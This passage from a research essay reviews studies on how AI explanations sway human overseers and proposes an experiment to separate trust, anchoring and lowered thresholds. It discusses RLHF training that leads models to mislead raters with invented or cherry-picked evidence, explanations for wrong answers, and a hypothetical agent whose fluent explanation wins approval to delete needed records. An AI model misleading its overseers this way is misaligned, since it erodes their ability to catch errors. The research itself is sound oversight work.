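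The calibration error has risen from zero to .10, but discrimination has not changed, because every output keeps its place in the ranking. The AUC is still about .68, counting ties as half. If the organisation knew about the rise, it could move the threshold to 90% and make exactly the same decisions as before.

Coherent explanations could do more damage if they raised confidence only in wrong outputs. The same 155 mistakes would pass, but among 575 outputs instead of 750. The AUC would fall to about .46, slightly worse than guessing, and no new threshold could restore the original decisions. Average confidence would rise by less than three points, so an organisation that monitored only the average could easily miss the problem.

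## What AI explanations do to the acceptance of right and wrong answers

A model can write a coherent case for a wrong answer, because it often produces the answer first and the explanation second. To create test material for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) took twelve factual questions, each with two possible answers, and asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and why the wrong one was. It supplied both explanations every time, in much the same form as when they simply asked the question. Nine of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were internally consistent. The agent in the database case might likewise have produced its story about the old billing system after proposing to delete the table.

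### Explanations and the model's actual reasons

An explanation written after an answer may have had no part in producing it. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* therefore distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model reached the answer) from its plausibility (whether people find it coherent and understandable) and its utility (whether it helps them decide well). Readers can judge plausibility themselves, but they need access to the model's internals to check faithfulness.

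Many people assume that AI explanations are faithful anyway. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine of them thought its responses showed, at least roughly, how it had reached the answer, often because the response came in steps or cited sources. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea.

A reasoning trace can help a model without being a sound argument, even though the model writes it before the answer. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers trained models on school mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions that a program could check. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the models' right answers came with an invalid trace. Other models, trained on solutions with some of the words shuffled, were almost as accurate even though none of their traces passed the check. The researchers conclude that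 a trace's coherent look can come from the training data. They did not test whether the traces reflected the models' internal reasoning, and a model might do useful reasoning internally while writing an invalid trace.

### Training on approval

Training can also favour convincing explanations because, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, a mistake that raters overlook earns the same reward as correct work. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to observe this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In one task, a small model read a question about a long story, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The training rewarded outputs that scored well with a reward model, an automatic scorer built from human preferences. People then had three minutes with the story to decide which answer was right.

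Training a model with a reward model built from general chat preferences raised human approval of its answers by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed their correctness. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7% of its answers before and 70.2% afterwards. The evaluators' comments suggested that the trained model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to make consistent but untrue arguments.

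*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* was for a time a standard example of approval training gone wrong. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that the training had given the model little chance to learn the right answers. The software cut the stories that the questions were about so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was never given the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time regardless of the question, and wrote an argument for it.

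They then supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. The newer model may account for part of the improvement. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the models in a second task, programming. In that task, approval had risen by 14.3 points and the software had cut off about a third of the prompts. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

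Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply that appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They say that withholding the story from the reward model imitates a real rater, who has no time to check a long source against every output. This makes the result more relevant to oversight, though it reveals little about approval training in general. It suggests that the model learns to sound right when whoever gives the reward can't check the answer. An overseer who rates work without being able to read the logs may be giving rewards of this kind.

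### Five ways to present the same answers

The effect of convincing explanations on overseers depends on whether people accept more wrong answers after reading them. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow much of the mathematics, physics and chemistry but could rarely solve the problems themselves.

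Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgment on top of $3. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the rest varied. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone;
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace;
- the answer with a summary of that trace, which a different model wrote;
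- the answer with a supporting explanation, for which another model had the instruction to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't;
- the answer with a dual explanation, which argues both for and against it.

The paper reports the share of answers that people accepted and the share of those accepted answers that were wrong. Since exactly half of all the answers were wrong, multiplying the two figures and doubling the result gives the share of wrong answers that people accepted. When people saw only the answer, this was .573 × .473 × 2, or about 54%.

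| What people saw | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| Supporting explanation | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| Dual explanation | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

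In Palod and colleagues' study, people told right answers from wrong ones better in every condition with an explanation than when they saw the answer alone. People who saw the reasoning trace accepted many more right answers and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. The supporting explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points and of right answers by almost 14. These figures support a milder conclusion than the paper's description of reasoning traces and supporting explanations as "persuasive but not informative".

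Palod and colleagues go further in the introduction, writing that traces and supporting explanations "significantly increased false trust". They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and by that measure it was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%, compared with 40.9% to 43.9% for the explanations. They also write that only the dual explanation led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone, but the summary did too, by smaller margins.

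The significance tests don't show how adding a supporting explanation or a trace to the answer affects people's judgments, because every test compares some condition with the dual explanation. People judged answers more accurately with the dual explanation than with the answer alone (p = .032), and accepted fewer wrong answers with it than with a supporting explanation (p = .017). These were the only two significant results in twelve tests of people's judgments, so one of them could be due to chance. People also accepted fewer wrong answers with the dual explanation than with the answer alone, but this difference was not significant (p = .156).

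Each figure for wrong answers rests on about 100 judgments. A rough calculation that treats those judgments as independent suggests that a supporting explanation could have lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by as much as 10 percentage points or raised it by as much as 18, so it could be a useful safeguard or a serious hazard. By the same method, the rise in right answers accepted is only just distinguishable from chance.

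Explanations may help most on problems people cannot solve themselves. On problems that participants said they could not solve, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly when shown the answer alone, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 51.2% with a supporting explanation and between 56.7% and 58.9% with the other three kinds. On problems they claimed to know at once, accuracy was highest with the answer alone, at 80.0%, and fell to 63.6% with the trace. But few participants claimed to know the answers, so the second comparison rests on very few judgments.

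### The feeling of understanding

After each judgment, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the supporting explanations and only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. R1, the model that produced the answers, had written the traces. A different model had written the supporting explanations afterwards, with no information about how R1 had reached its answers. Participants therefore reported understanding R1's process most often when they read the text least likely to describe it faithfully.

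People accepted answers more often when they found the trace helpful. From the published figures, people who found a trace helpful accepted about 84% of the wrong answers, while those who did not accepted about 22%. An unhelpful trace was only a weak sign that the answer was wrong, since about 56% of answers with an unhelpful trace were wrong, compared with 45% of those with a helpful one. That difference is far too small to justify the gap in acceptance.

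Participants rated the trace only after judging the answer, so the cause is uncertain. They may have accepted the answer because they could follow the trace, or they may have accepted it for some other reason and then rated the trace more favorably. The second explanation would resemble a coherence shift.

Rewriting a rambling trace as a fluent summary could remove a warning sign. The gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers was smaller with the summary than with the full trace (15 points versus 21), but with so few people, this difference could easily be chance.

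### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each answered eight two-choice questions about unusual facts with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Each participant saw every combination of right or wrong answers, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources.

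| What people saw | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People followed Theta's wrong answers more than its right ones even without an explanation, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong. Comparing the rows shows that an explanation made people follow Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. The increase was 11.0 points for right answers and 4.6 points for wrong ones.

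Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the system is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If these effects held for any system, explanations from one that is right half the time would do more harm than good once accepting a wrong answer was about 2.4 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. For a system that is right 90% of the time, the threshold would be about 22 times. In the database case, a needless rejection wastes a few minutes of the overseer's time, while a wrong approval destroys records that the tax report needs, so even the higher ratio is plausible.

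Explanations also made participants less likely to write a follow-up question that they would like to ask. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65.3% wrote one, compared with 27.6% when it included an explanation. Such questions might help an overseer discover a cause that the explanation leaves out.

The most direct evidence on coherence in this experiment comes from three explanations for wrong answers that happened to contradict themselves. People followed 69.7% of the wrong answers with these explanations, 83.3% of those with consistent explanations, and about 73% of those with no explanation. Consistent explanations thus seem to have made people more likely to accept wrong answers, an effect that disappeared when the explanation contradicted itself.

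Coherence may not be the reason, because each contradiction also revealed the right answer. One of Theta's explanations put more than two-thirds of South America's people in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share only about half. Another described skin as having a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but put skin at 64% and lungs at 83%. The third described the platypus as the only mammal that does not give birth to live young, but also mentioned the echidna, which lays eggs too. Readers may have distrusted an explanation because it contradicted itself, or they may have used the fact that refuted it. The researchers had not added the contradictions deliberately, so the questions with contradictions may also have differed in difficulty from the others. A better test would add a contradiction that reveals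 nothing about the right answer.

Unlike explanations, sources shown on their own raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. The links were real and mostly accurate, which overseers can't always count on. Most people (189 of the 308) never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people reached the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a link and 24.2% if they did not, though those who opened links may have been more careful to begin with. Much of the benefit disappeared when an explanation accompanied the sources, with people following 76.9% of the wrong answers.

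People may rely on an AI system's explanation instead of checking the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren et al., 2026), people could inspect the evidence behind an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. They did so less often when the system also explained its verdicts in ordinary language, though they still checked when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. When a wrong verdict comes with a fluent explanation, they lack that reason to check.

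### When explanations help people catch errors

In studies from 2026, the effects of AI explanations range from harmful to clearly helpful. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI system's predictions were fairly good at telling when to follow them. Explanations made people rely on the system more, but reliance rose at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones, so accuracy did not improve.

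*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a small benefit from explanations. The AI system drew on more than one kind of data and gave either a single recommendation or a separate one for each kind. Explanations raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 points with the single recommendation and 3.8 points with the separate ones. People overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As with Palod and colleagues' reasoning trace, the explanations showed no sign of making people better at catching errors.

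People did become better at judging when to accept an AI's answers in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI model answered 60% of the questions correctly by itself.

| Help that people received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI answer only | 48.5% |
| AI answer with the model's probabilities | 47.0% |
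| AI answer with an expert's explanation | 55.5% |
| AI answer with an AI explanation | 72.5% |

People who read the AI explanations agreed with 89.2% of the model's right answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones, both the highest rates in the experiment. They were also the only group to outperform the model, though they still failed to recover from just over half of its errors. The published test statistics imply a small sample of only 80 to 90 participants in total.

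One likely reason for the benefit is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check each step of an explanation against the question. Kim and colleagues' participants could check a claim about echidnas only by opening a link. Palod and colleagues' exam problems were also self-contained, but most participants lacked the training to check the working. In Kim and colleagues' study, adding links to an explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%, which fits this account. But the links also supplied new information, and comparing separate experiments can't establish that ease of checking caused the LSAT result. If ease of checking was the cause, the agent's explanation would be safer for an overseer who can search the shop's code than for one who has only the explanation and the log.

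The effect of explanations also depends on what the model was trained to achieve. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used records of real people's decisions to train a model to write explanations that lead readers to the right decision. Readers judged whether a person or an AI system had written a text. They were right 50.2% of the time with the text alone and 63.8% with the trained model's explanations. The five other kinds of explanation tested helped people recognise human writing, but none raised accuracy on AI-written texts above 50%.

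That result depended on testing the explanations on people. An AI model standing in for a participant was right 76.4% of the time with the untrained explanations, while people given the same explanations scored close to chance. The researchers suspect that the model could already recognise AI writing and did not need the explanations. A developer who tested explanations only on AI readers could therefore greatly overestimate how useful they are to people.

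Readers' preferences are also an unreliable guide to which explanations help them find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), 50 people compared several ways of presenting a model's reasoning. Simple step-by-step traces helped them find errors better than the format they preferred.

People's view of the verdict may also affect how they see the reasoning. In the moral-scenario experiment by Park and colleagues, trust depended mainly on whether people agreed with the AI system's verdict, even when its reasoning was flawed. People who agreed more also reported fewer errors. Agreement may have made them read less critically, which would be consistent with a coherence shift. But people who missed an error also had less reason to disagree, so the correlation doesn't show whether agreement led people to miss errors or missing errors led them to agree.

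### Arguments on the reader's side

If agreement makes people less critical, a model that argues for whatever its reader already believes could be especially harmful. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested how far such arguments move people. They gave 1,500 participants a selection from 30 decision tasks, such as forecasting the stock market or sharing money. Participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic, or no chatbot before deciding.

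The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet after using it, people with opposite leanings were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had not used a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart. The more sycophantic version weakened the convergence but did not leave people significantly further apart than those with no chatbot.

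Information seems to explain much of this. Choices converged more when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more facts. On tasks with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot made people slightly more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that flattery made criticism easier to accept. They suggest that people expect a chatbot to take their side, and that people adjust for this. Choices converged less among people who used AI tools less than once a week, which fits this account, though these people may differ in other ways.

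AI systems can still persuade people. Conlon and Schwardmann cite several experiments in which researchers deliberately built persuasive AI systems. They also cite a study of four polarised political issues in which standard models did not change people's attitudes, but versions given stronger instructions to agree or disagree with the user sometimes did.

These findings suggest that readers don't simply accept one-sided arguments. An overseer who expects an agent to defend its own proposal can likewise discount what it says. But the agent in the database case raises no opposing arguments, whereas the chatbots raised some. The overseer could discount everything the agent says about the old billing system and still not think of the tax report.

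## Do overseers reweigh the evidence or simply defer?

An overseer who approves the database change may not have changed their mind about the log entry. They may have trusted an agent that is usually right, wanted to finish the review, or decided that the evidence was mixed but good enough. The shop loses its records in every case, so we can't tell why the overseer approved the change by counting wrong approvals. The reason affects which safeguards could work. A record of the overseer's original ratings might reveal that they later re-rated the evidence, but it would do little for someone who still finds the log entry worrying and approves anyway.

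### Five ways to accept a wrong answer

Trusting an accurate model is often sensible, even when it turns out to be wrong. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, uses this argument to criticize a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues. They told participants that an AI model for predicting students' results was 85% accurate, and chose practice questions that fitted the claim. In the main test they reversed eight of the model's predictions, which cut its accuracy to 58%. They blamed anchoring bias when participants followed the wrong predictions. Collins objects that people who believe a model is 85% accurate ought to rely on it, and that they could avoid all its mistakes only by ignoring it.

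An overseer could approve the database change because of the agent's track record, without re-rating any of the evidence. Suppose that 95% of the agent's past deletions were safe, and that a recent log entry is four times as common for tables still in use as for abandoned ones. The entry cuts the odds of a safe deletion from 19:1 to 4.75:1, or about 83%. This overseer has given the log entry its full weight and still thinks the change is probably safe, though a 17% chance of losing the records may be too high to accept. If this kind of trust explains overreliance, acceptance should rise and fall with the model's known accuracy, and an explanation should raise acceptance only as much as its contents justify.

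People sometimes trust AI systems less than they should, which simple deference can't explain. In research described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, fact-checkers saw an AI system's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the system was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone, and they sometimes overruled it even when its estimate was 95%.

Overseers may also defer to save effort. If an agent rarely fails, they find nothing in most checks, yet each check still takes time. Knowledge at Wharton reports work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon suggesting that organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate human overseers as AI systems become more reliable. If overseers defer for this reason, we would expect them to review quickly and leave logs unopened. They would not be reweighing evidence such as the backup record, because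 they would never have looked at it.

An overseer might instead anchor on the AI system's answer because they see it first. In a 1974 experiment that Collins describes, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel before asking people what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw it stop at 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%. The wheel's number had nothing to do with the question, so trust can't explain the difference. If overseers anchor on an AI system's answer, it should influence them even when they know it is arbitrary, and an answer without reasons should influence them about as much as one with reasons.

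Another possibility is that the overseer's evidence threshold falls, meaning they require less support before accepting a conclusion. An overseer might find the log entry as worrying as before, but no longer think that one such entry is enough to block the change. The ratings would stay the same while approvals increased.

A coherence shift changes the ratings themselves. It should also affect the ratings of evidence that isn't in the explanation, if that evidence bears on the same decision. The assigned-verdict study showed that a conclusion can have this effect on jurors even when it contains no information about the case.

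Collins points out that researchers who observe only whether participants disagree with the AI system can't tell anchoring from deference. A participant who agrees may have started from the AI's prediction and adjusted too little, or may defer unless there is a clear reason not to. Palod and colleagues face the same limit because they recorded which answers people accepted but not how those people rated the evidence.

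### Screening ideas with and without a narrative

The most relevant field experiment took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 entries, making 3,002 decisions. An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, reports that the entries came from a 2024 competition on health equity and that the evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community screeners. They judged each entry against objective criteria, which they could check against facts, and subjective criteria, which called for opinion.

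Screeners evaluated entries alone, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, or with that recommendation and a narrative justifying it. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of these three conditions, so differences between conditions are good evidence of what the AI help caused.

Screeners with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with GPT-4 than screeners without it. This figure combines both kinds of help, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the narratives. Unaided screeners never saw a recommendation, so their "agreement" is how often they happened to reach the same verdict as GPT-4. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of a newer version of the study, puts agreement at 54% without help and roughly 75% in both AI groups, a gap of 21 percentage points. The 19% is probably also a difference in percentage points,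 since a 19% increase on 54% would reach only about 64%.

If agreement was about the same in both AI groups, most of the increase came from the recommendation rather than the narrative. In the earlier version, narratives made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing an entry or failing it on objective criteria. But when GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on subjective criteria, screeners who saw a narrative followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation. Experts and community screeners responded similarly.

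The versions differ on decision quality. According to the 2025 abstract, both AI groups made better decisions than unaided screeners, and adding narratives to the recommendations did not improve decisions further. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in the newer version bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with narratives did not. So it is unclear whether a recommendation with a narrative is better than no help, but neither version showed that it was better than a recommendation alone.

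The harm came from good entries that screeners rejected. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, describes these cases in the ESSEC Knowledge podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry that experts rated highly, screeners overruled it 80% of the time if they saw only the recommendation and 40% of the time if they also saw a narrative. The experiment had only 48 entries, so this drop may depend on a handful of GPT-4's mistakes.

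### Why consistency may not be the cause

Lane and colleagues found that screeners agreed more with narratives that were more persuasive and more consistent across the criteria. They suggest that people use a narrative's coherence as a shortcut when deciding. This is close to what the coherence hypothesis predicts, but the researchers randomised whether screeners saw a narrative, not how consistent it was.

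The quality of the entries could explain the link between consistent narratives and agreement. A very weak entry fails on almost every criterion, so GPT-4 can easily write a consistent case against it, and a careful screener would reject it even without the narrative. A better entry with one serious flaw would produce a more mixed narrative and more disagreement. Consistency would then accompany agreement without causing it. Researchers could test this by writing a consistent and an inconsistent narrative for the same entry and verdict, then assigning them to screeners at random.

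An experiment on narratives in general gives the causal reading some support. In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) studied people who tried to influence how others interpreted objective information. How well a narrative fitted the facts was a key factor in how persuasive it was, and people tailored their narratives to fit. But it is fairly sensible to be persuaded by fit with the facts, and such fit is different from GPT-4's opinions on several criteria agreeing with one another.

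Even if consistency did cause agreement, it need not have caused a coherence shift, in which screeners re-rate the evidence to make it cohere. Agreement would also rise if screeners treated a tidy narrative as a sign of competent work and followed it, while privately rating the entry's originality as highly as before.

The saving-effort account fits some of the results. The newer version, as quoted by Wright, attributes the loss of useful disagreement to "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". The researchers also tracked screeners' mouse activity. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective criteria, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a narrative. For rejections on subjective criteria, however, a 2024 revision of *The Narrative AI Advantage?* reports that deeper engagement went with more agreement, particularly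 when there was no narrative.

The results on the subjective criteria fit a coherence shift better than they fit effort-saving alone, which predicts that the screeners who engaged least would agree most. Someone who thinks longer about an ambiguous entry has more opportunity to reinterpret it. Clicks are a crude measure of engagement, though, because a screener may click more to find the evidence or to look for support for a decision they have already made.

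### When a coin chooses the agent's opinion

In the screening experiment, GPT-4's recommendations contained real information about the entries. An Anthropic trial removed that complication by using a coin flip to decide what the agent favoured. For the trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each worked for about an hour with the coding agent Claude Code, made four analytical decisions and then recommended either expanding or ending the programme.

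*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes analysts working with an AI agent on decisions where both options were defensible, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs. Hidden instructions told the agent which option to argue for, but also to stay honest and give way if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's assigned opinion had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = .069).

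The analysts didn't know about the coin, so they may have had good reason to trust the agent. Following a capable assistant also does little harm when either option is acceptable. The agent's opinion made analysts 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken. That is harder to reconcile with anchoring, because analysts anchored on their own first answers should have moved less.

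When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. The arguments may have changed how the analysts saw the evidence, or the analysts may have deferred to the agent and borrowed its reasons later. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Their analysis plan was public, but KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that they registered it only after the first 17 participants had started.

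### Measuring the evidence threshold

Signal detection theory is a way of separating how well people tell cases apart from how readily they say yes. Suppose an overseer reviews 200 proposed changes, of which 100 are safe and 100 are unsafe. The hit rate *H* is the share of safe changes they approve, and the false alarm rate *F* is the share of unsafe changes they approve. Two measures combine these rates:

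$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,Z(H) + Z(F)\,]$$

The function *z* converts a rate into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about -1. Sensitivity, *d′*, is higher when the overseer tells safe changes from unsafe ones more accurately. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence the overseer requires before approving a change. It is positive when they are reluctant to approve and negative when they approve readily.

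In this invented example, the agent starts attaching explanations to its proposals:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Safe changes approved, out of 100 | 69 | 84 |
| Unsafe changes approved, out of 100 | 16 | 31 |
| Correct decisions, out of 200 | 153 | 153 |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Threshold, *c* | 0.25 | -0.25 |

Accuracy and sensitivity are the same, but overseers approve almost twice as many unsafe changes. An organisation that tracked only the share of correct decisions would not notice this increase.

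Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for this pattern in an experiment with 290 people in the United Kingdom. Participants saw 16 words, including misleading ones, and judged whether a given theme connected some of them. They were randomly assigned to receive one of four kinds of AI help or none. GPT-4 had generated the help beforehand, and it was right 70% of the time. Everyone did ten practice trials with feedback and ten test trials without feedback.

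| Help that participants received | Change in threshold compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | -0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | -0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | -0.21 |
| Tools for exploring the evidence, with no recommendation | -0.09 (not significant) |

All three designs with a recommendation lowered the threshold, and the one with an explanation lowered it most. The threshold fell further between practice and test when the recommendation was plain or explained. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between conditions, though small differences could be hard to detect with 20 trials per person. People who saw only a recommendation decided fastest, averaging 28.9 seconds, compared with 48.5 seconds for those who explored the evidence without one.

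Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. The experts in their study were ordinary participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle, which improved their sensitivity but didn't affect their threshold. Professional expertise may offer more protection. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe (2026) reports that clinicians diagnosing skin cancer were more likely to catch an AI system's errors, while non-experts deferred to it even when it was wrong. The two findings are compatible because better sensitivity alone would help clinicians catch errors.

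Lowering the threshold somewhat towards zero could be an improvement in a task where missing a theme is as bad as inventing one. The baseline in Benk and Miller's analysis was 1.16, which means people were very reluctant to accept a theme. A fall of 0.34 would still leave them more inclined to reject a theme than accept it. A lower threshold would be more worrying in the database case, where a wrong approval does far more harm than a needless rejection.

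### What a lower threshold could hide

A fall in the criterion *c* doesn't show whether overseers lowered their threshold for approval or rated the evidence more favorably. Suppose an overseer approves a change when their overall impression of its safety is strong enough. In the invented example, the explanations might have lowered the required strength by half a standard deviation, or they might have kept the same requirement but made every change seem half a standard deviation safer. Both would produce exactly the approvals in the table, with the same *d′* and the same fall in *c*.

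Plain deference can produce nearly the same result. Suppose a participant working alone accepts 30% of the real themes and 10% of the false ones, which gives a *d′* of 0.76 and a *c* of 0.90. The AI system accepts 70% of the real themes and 30% of the false ones. If the participant copies the system's answer on one trial in five, chosen at random, and otherwise judges as before, they accept 38% of the real themes and 14% of the false ones. Their *d′* hardly changes, from 0.76 to 0.77, but *c* falls from 0.90 to 0.69.

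That drop of 0.21 is close to what Benk and Miller observed with a bare recommendation, although this participant weighs the evidence exactly as before on the other four trials. The figures are invented, and the result depends on the AI system answering "yes" more often than the participant does, but they show that *c* can fall without anyone lowering their standards. Splitting the trials by the AI system's recommendation would help distinguish the two, because deference should raise acceptance after a "yes" and reduce it after a "no", whereas a generally lower threshold should raise acceptance after both.

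### A test that could decide

Lane and colleagues, Benk and Miller, and Herdagdelen and colleagues don't report ratings of individual pieces of evidence before and after an AI explanation. Wu and colleagues measured beliefs before and after an AI response, but they asked about the claim itself, not the individual pieces of evidence for it.

An experiment could combine the method of the Quest studies with realistic oversight cases:

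1. Participants rate each piece of evidence alone, in short unrelated scenarios, before they know what they will have to decide.
2. Researchers randomly assign them to read the full case with no AI help, a bare recommendation, a fluent explanation, or the statements from that explanation in scrambled order.
3. Participants rate every piece of evidence again, including some that the explanation never mentions.
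4. They approve or reject the proposed action.

The group without AI help is essential because ratings can change for other reasons. Students in the Quest experiments shifted their ratings with no AI system involved, and Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, found that scientists' evaluations of research ideas change over time. Researchers should therefore measure how much further ratings move towards the AI system's answer with AI help than without it. They should also include cases where the system recommends rejection, so that a general tendency to rate everything more favourably isn't mistaken for a coherence shift.

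Researchers need to choose carefully which evidence the explanation leaves out. A sensible overseer might trust the backup more after a bare recommendation, because a competent agent would have checked it before proposing a deletion, and that would be reasonable trust rather than a coherence shift. Researchers could avoid this by using facts that the agent had no access to, such as a technician's handwritten note about the backup drive, and by telling participants so. Each fact should also be connected to the explanation's claims only through the decision. If participants' ratings of the fact still move towards the agent's answer, neither new information nor trust in the agent can easily explain the change.

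The accounts predict different results:

| Account | Ratings of the evidence | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable trust | Change only where the explanation adds relevant information, equally in either order | Follow the AI system more when people know it is accurate |
| Saving effort | Change little, since people skip much of the evidence | Follow it most when people spend least time checking |
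| Anchoring | Change little | Move towards its answer, with or without reasons, even if people know a coin chose it |
| Lower threshold | Stay the same | More approvals from people with the same ratings |
| Re-rated evidence | Move towards its answer, even for facts it never mentions, and most after the fluent explanation | Follow the changed ratings |

To test the anchoring prediction, researchers would need an extra group who know that the recommendation was decided by a coin flip. Testing the saving-effort account would require recording how long participants spend on the task and which documents they open.

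A bare recommendation might produce a coherence shift, as the assigned verdict did. If the hypothesis about explanations is right, the fluent explanation should therefore produce a larger shift than either the recommendation alone or the scrambled statements, which contain the same claims but make the story harder to follow. Each statement would have to make sense by itself, or scrambling would remove information as well as order. Scrambling also reduces both fluency and coherence, so separating their effects would require another version that tells the same story in clumsy prose.

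If participants rate the evidence before deciding, their ratings can't be a justification invented afterwards. But Qiao and Lagnado found that judging items one at a time seems to make people add up the evidence instead of building a story, so this order could hide the effect. Researchers could have half the participants decide first and compare the two groups.

The sample would have to be fairly large. In the murder study by Simon and colleagues, changing one witness's certainty explained about 3% of the variation in how people rated the other evidence. An experiment comparing two groups would need roughly 130 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The difference between the effects of a fluent explanation and a scrambled one is probably smaller, so detecting it would take more people.

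More than one account may be right. Suppose 40% of the group without AI help approve a change, compared with 60% of those who read the explanation. Researchers could use the first group to estimate how approval depends on ratings of the evidence, then apply that relationship to the second group's ratings. If this predicts 48% approval, the changed ratings would account for 8 of the 20 extra percentage points, assuming that the ratings drive the decisions. Trust, saved effort, anchoring or a lower threshold would have to explain the other 12.

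## Showing the case against the AI's answer

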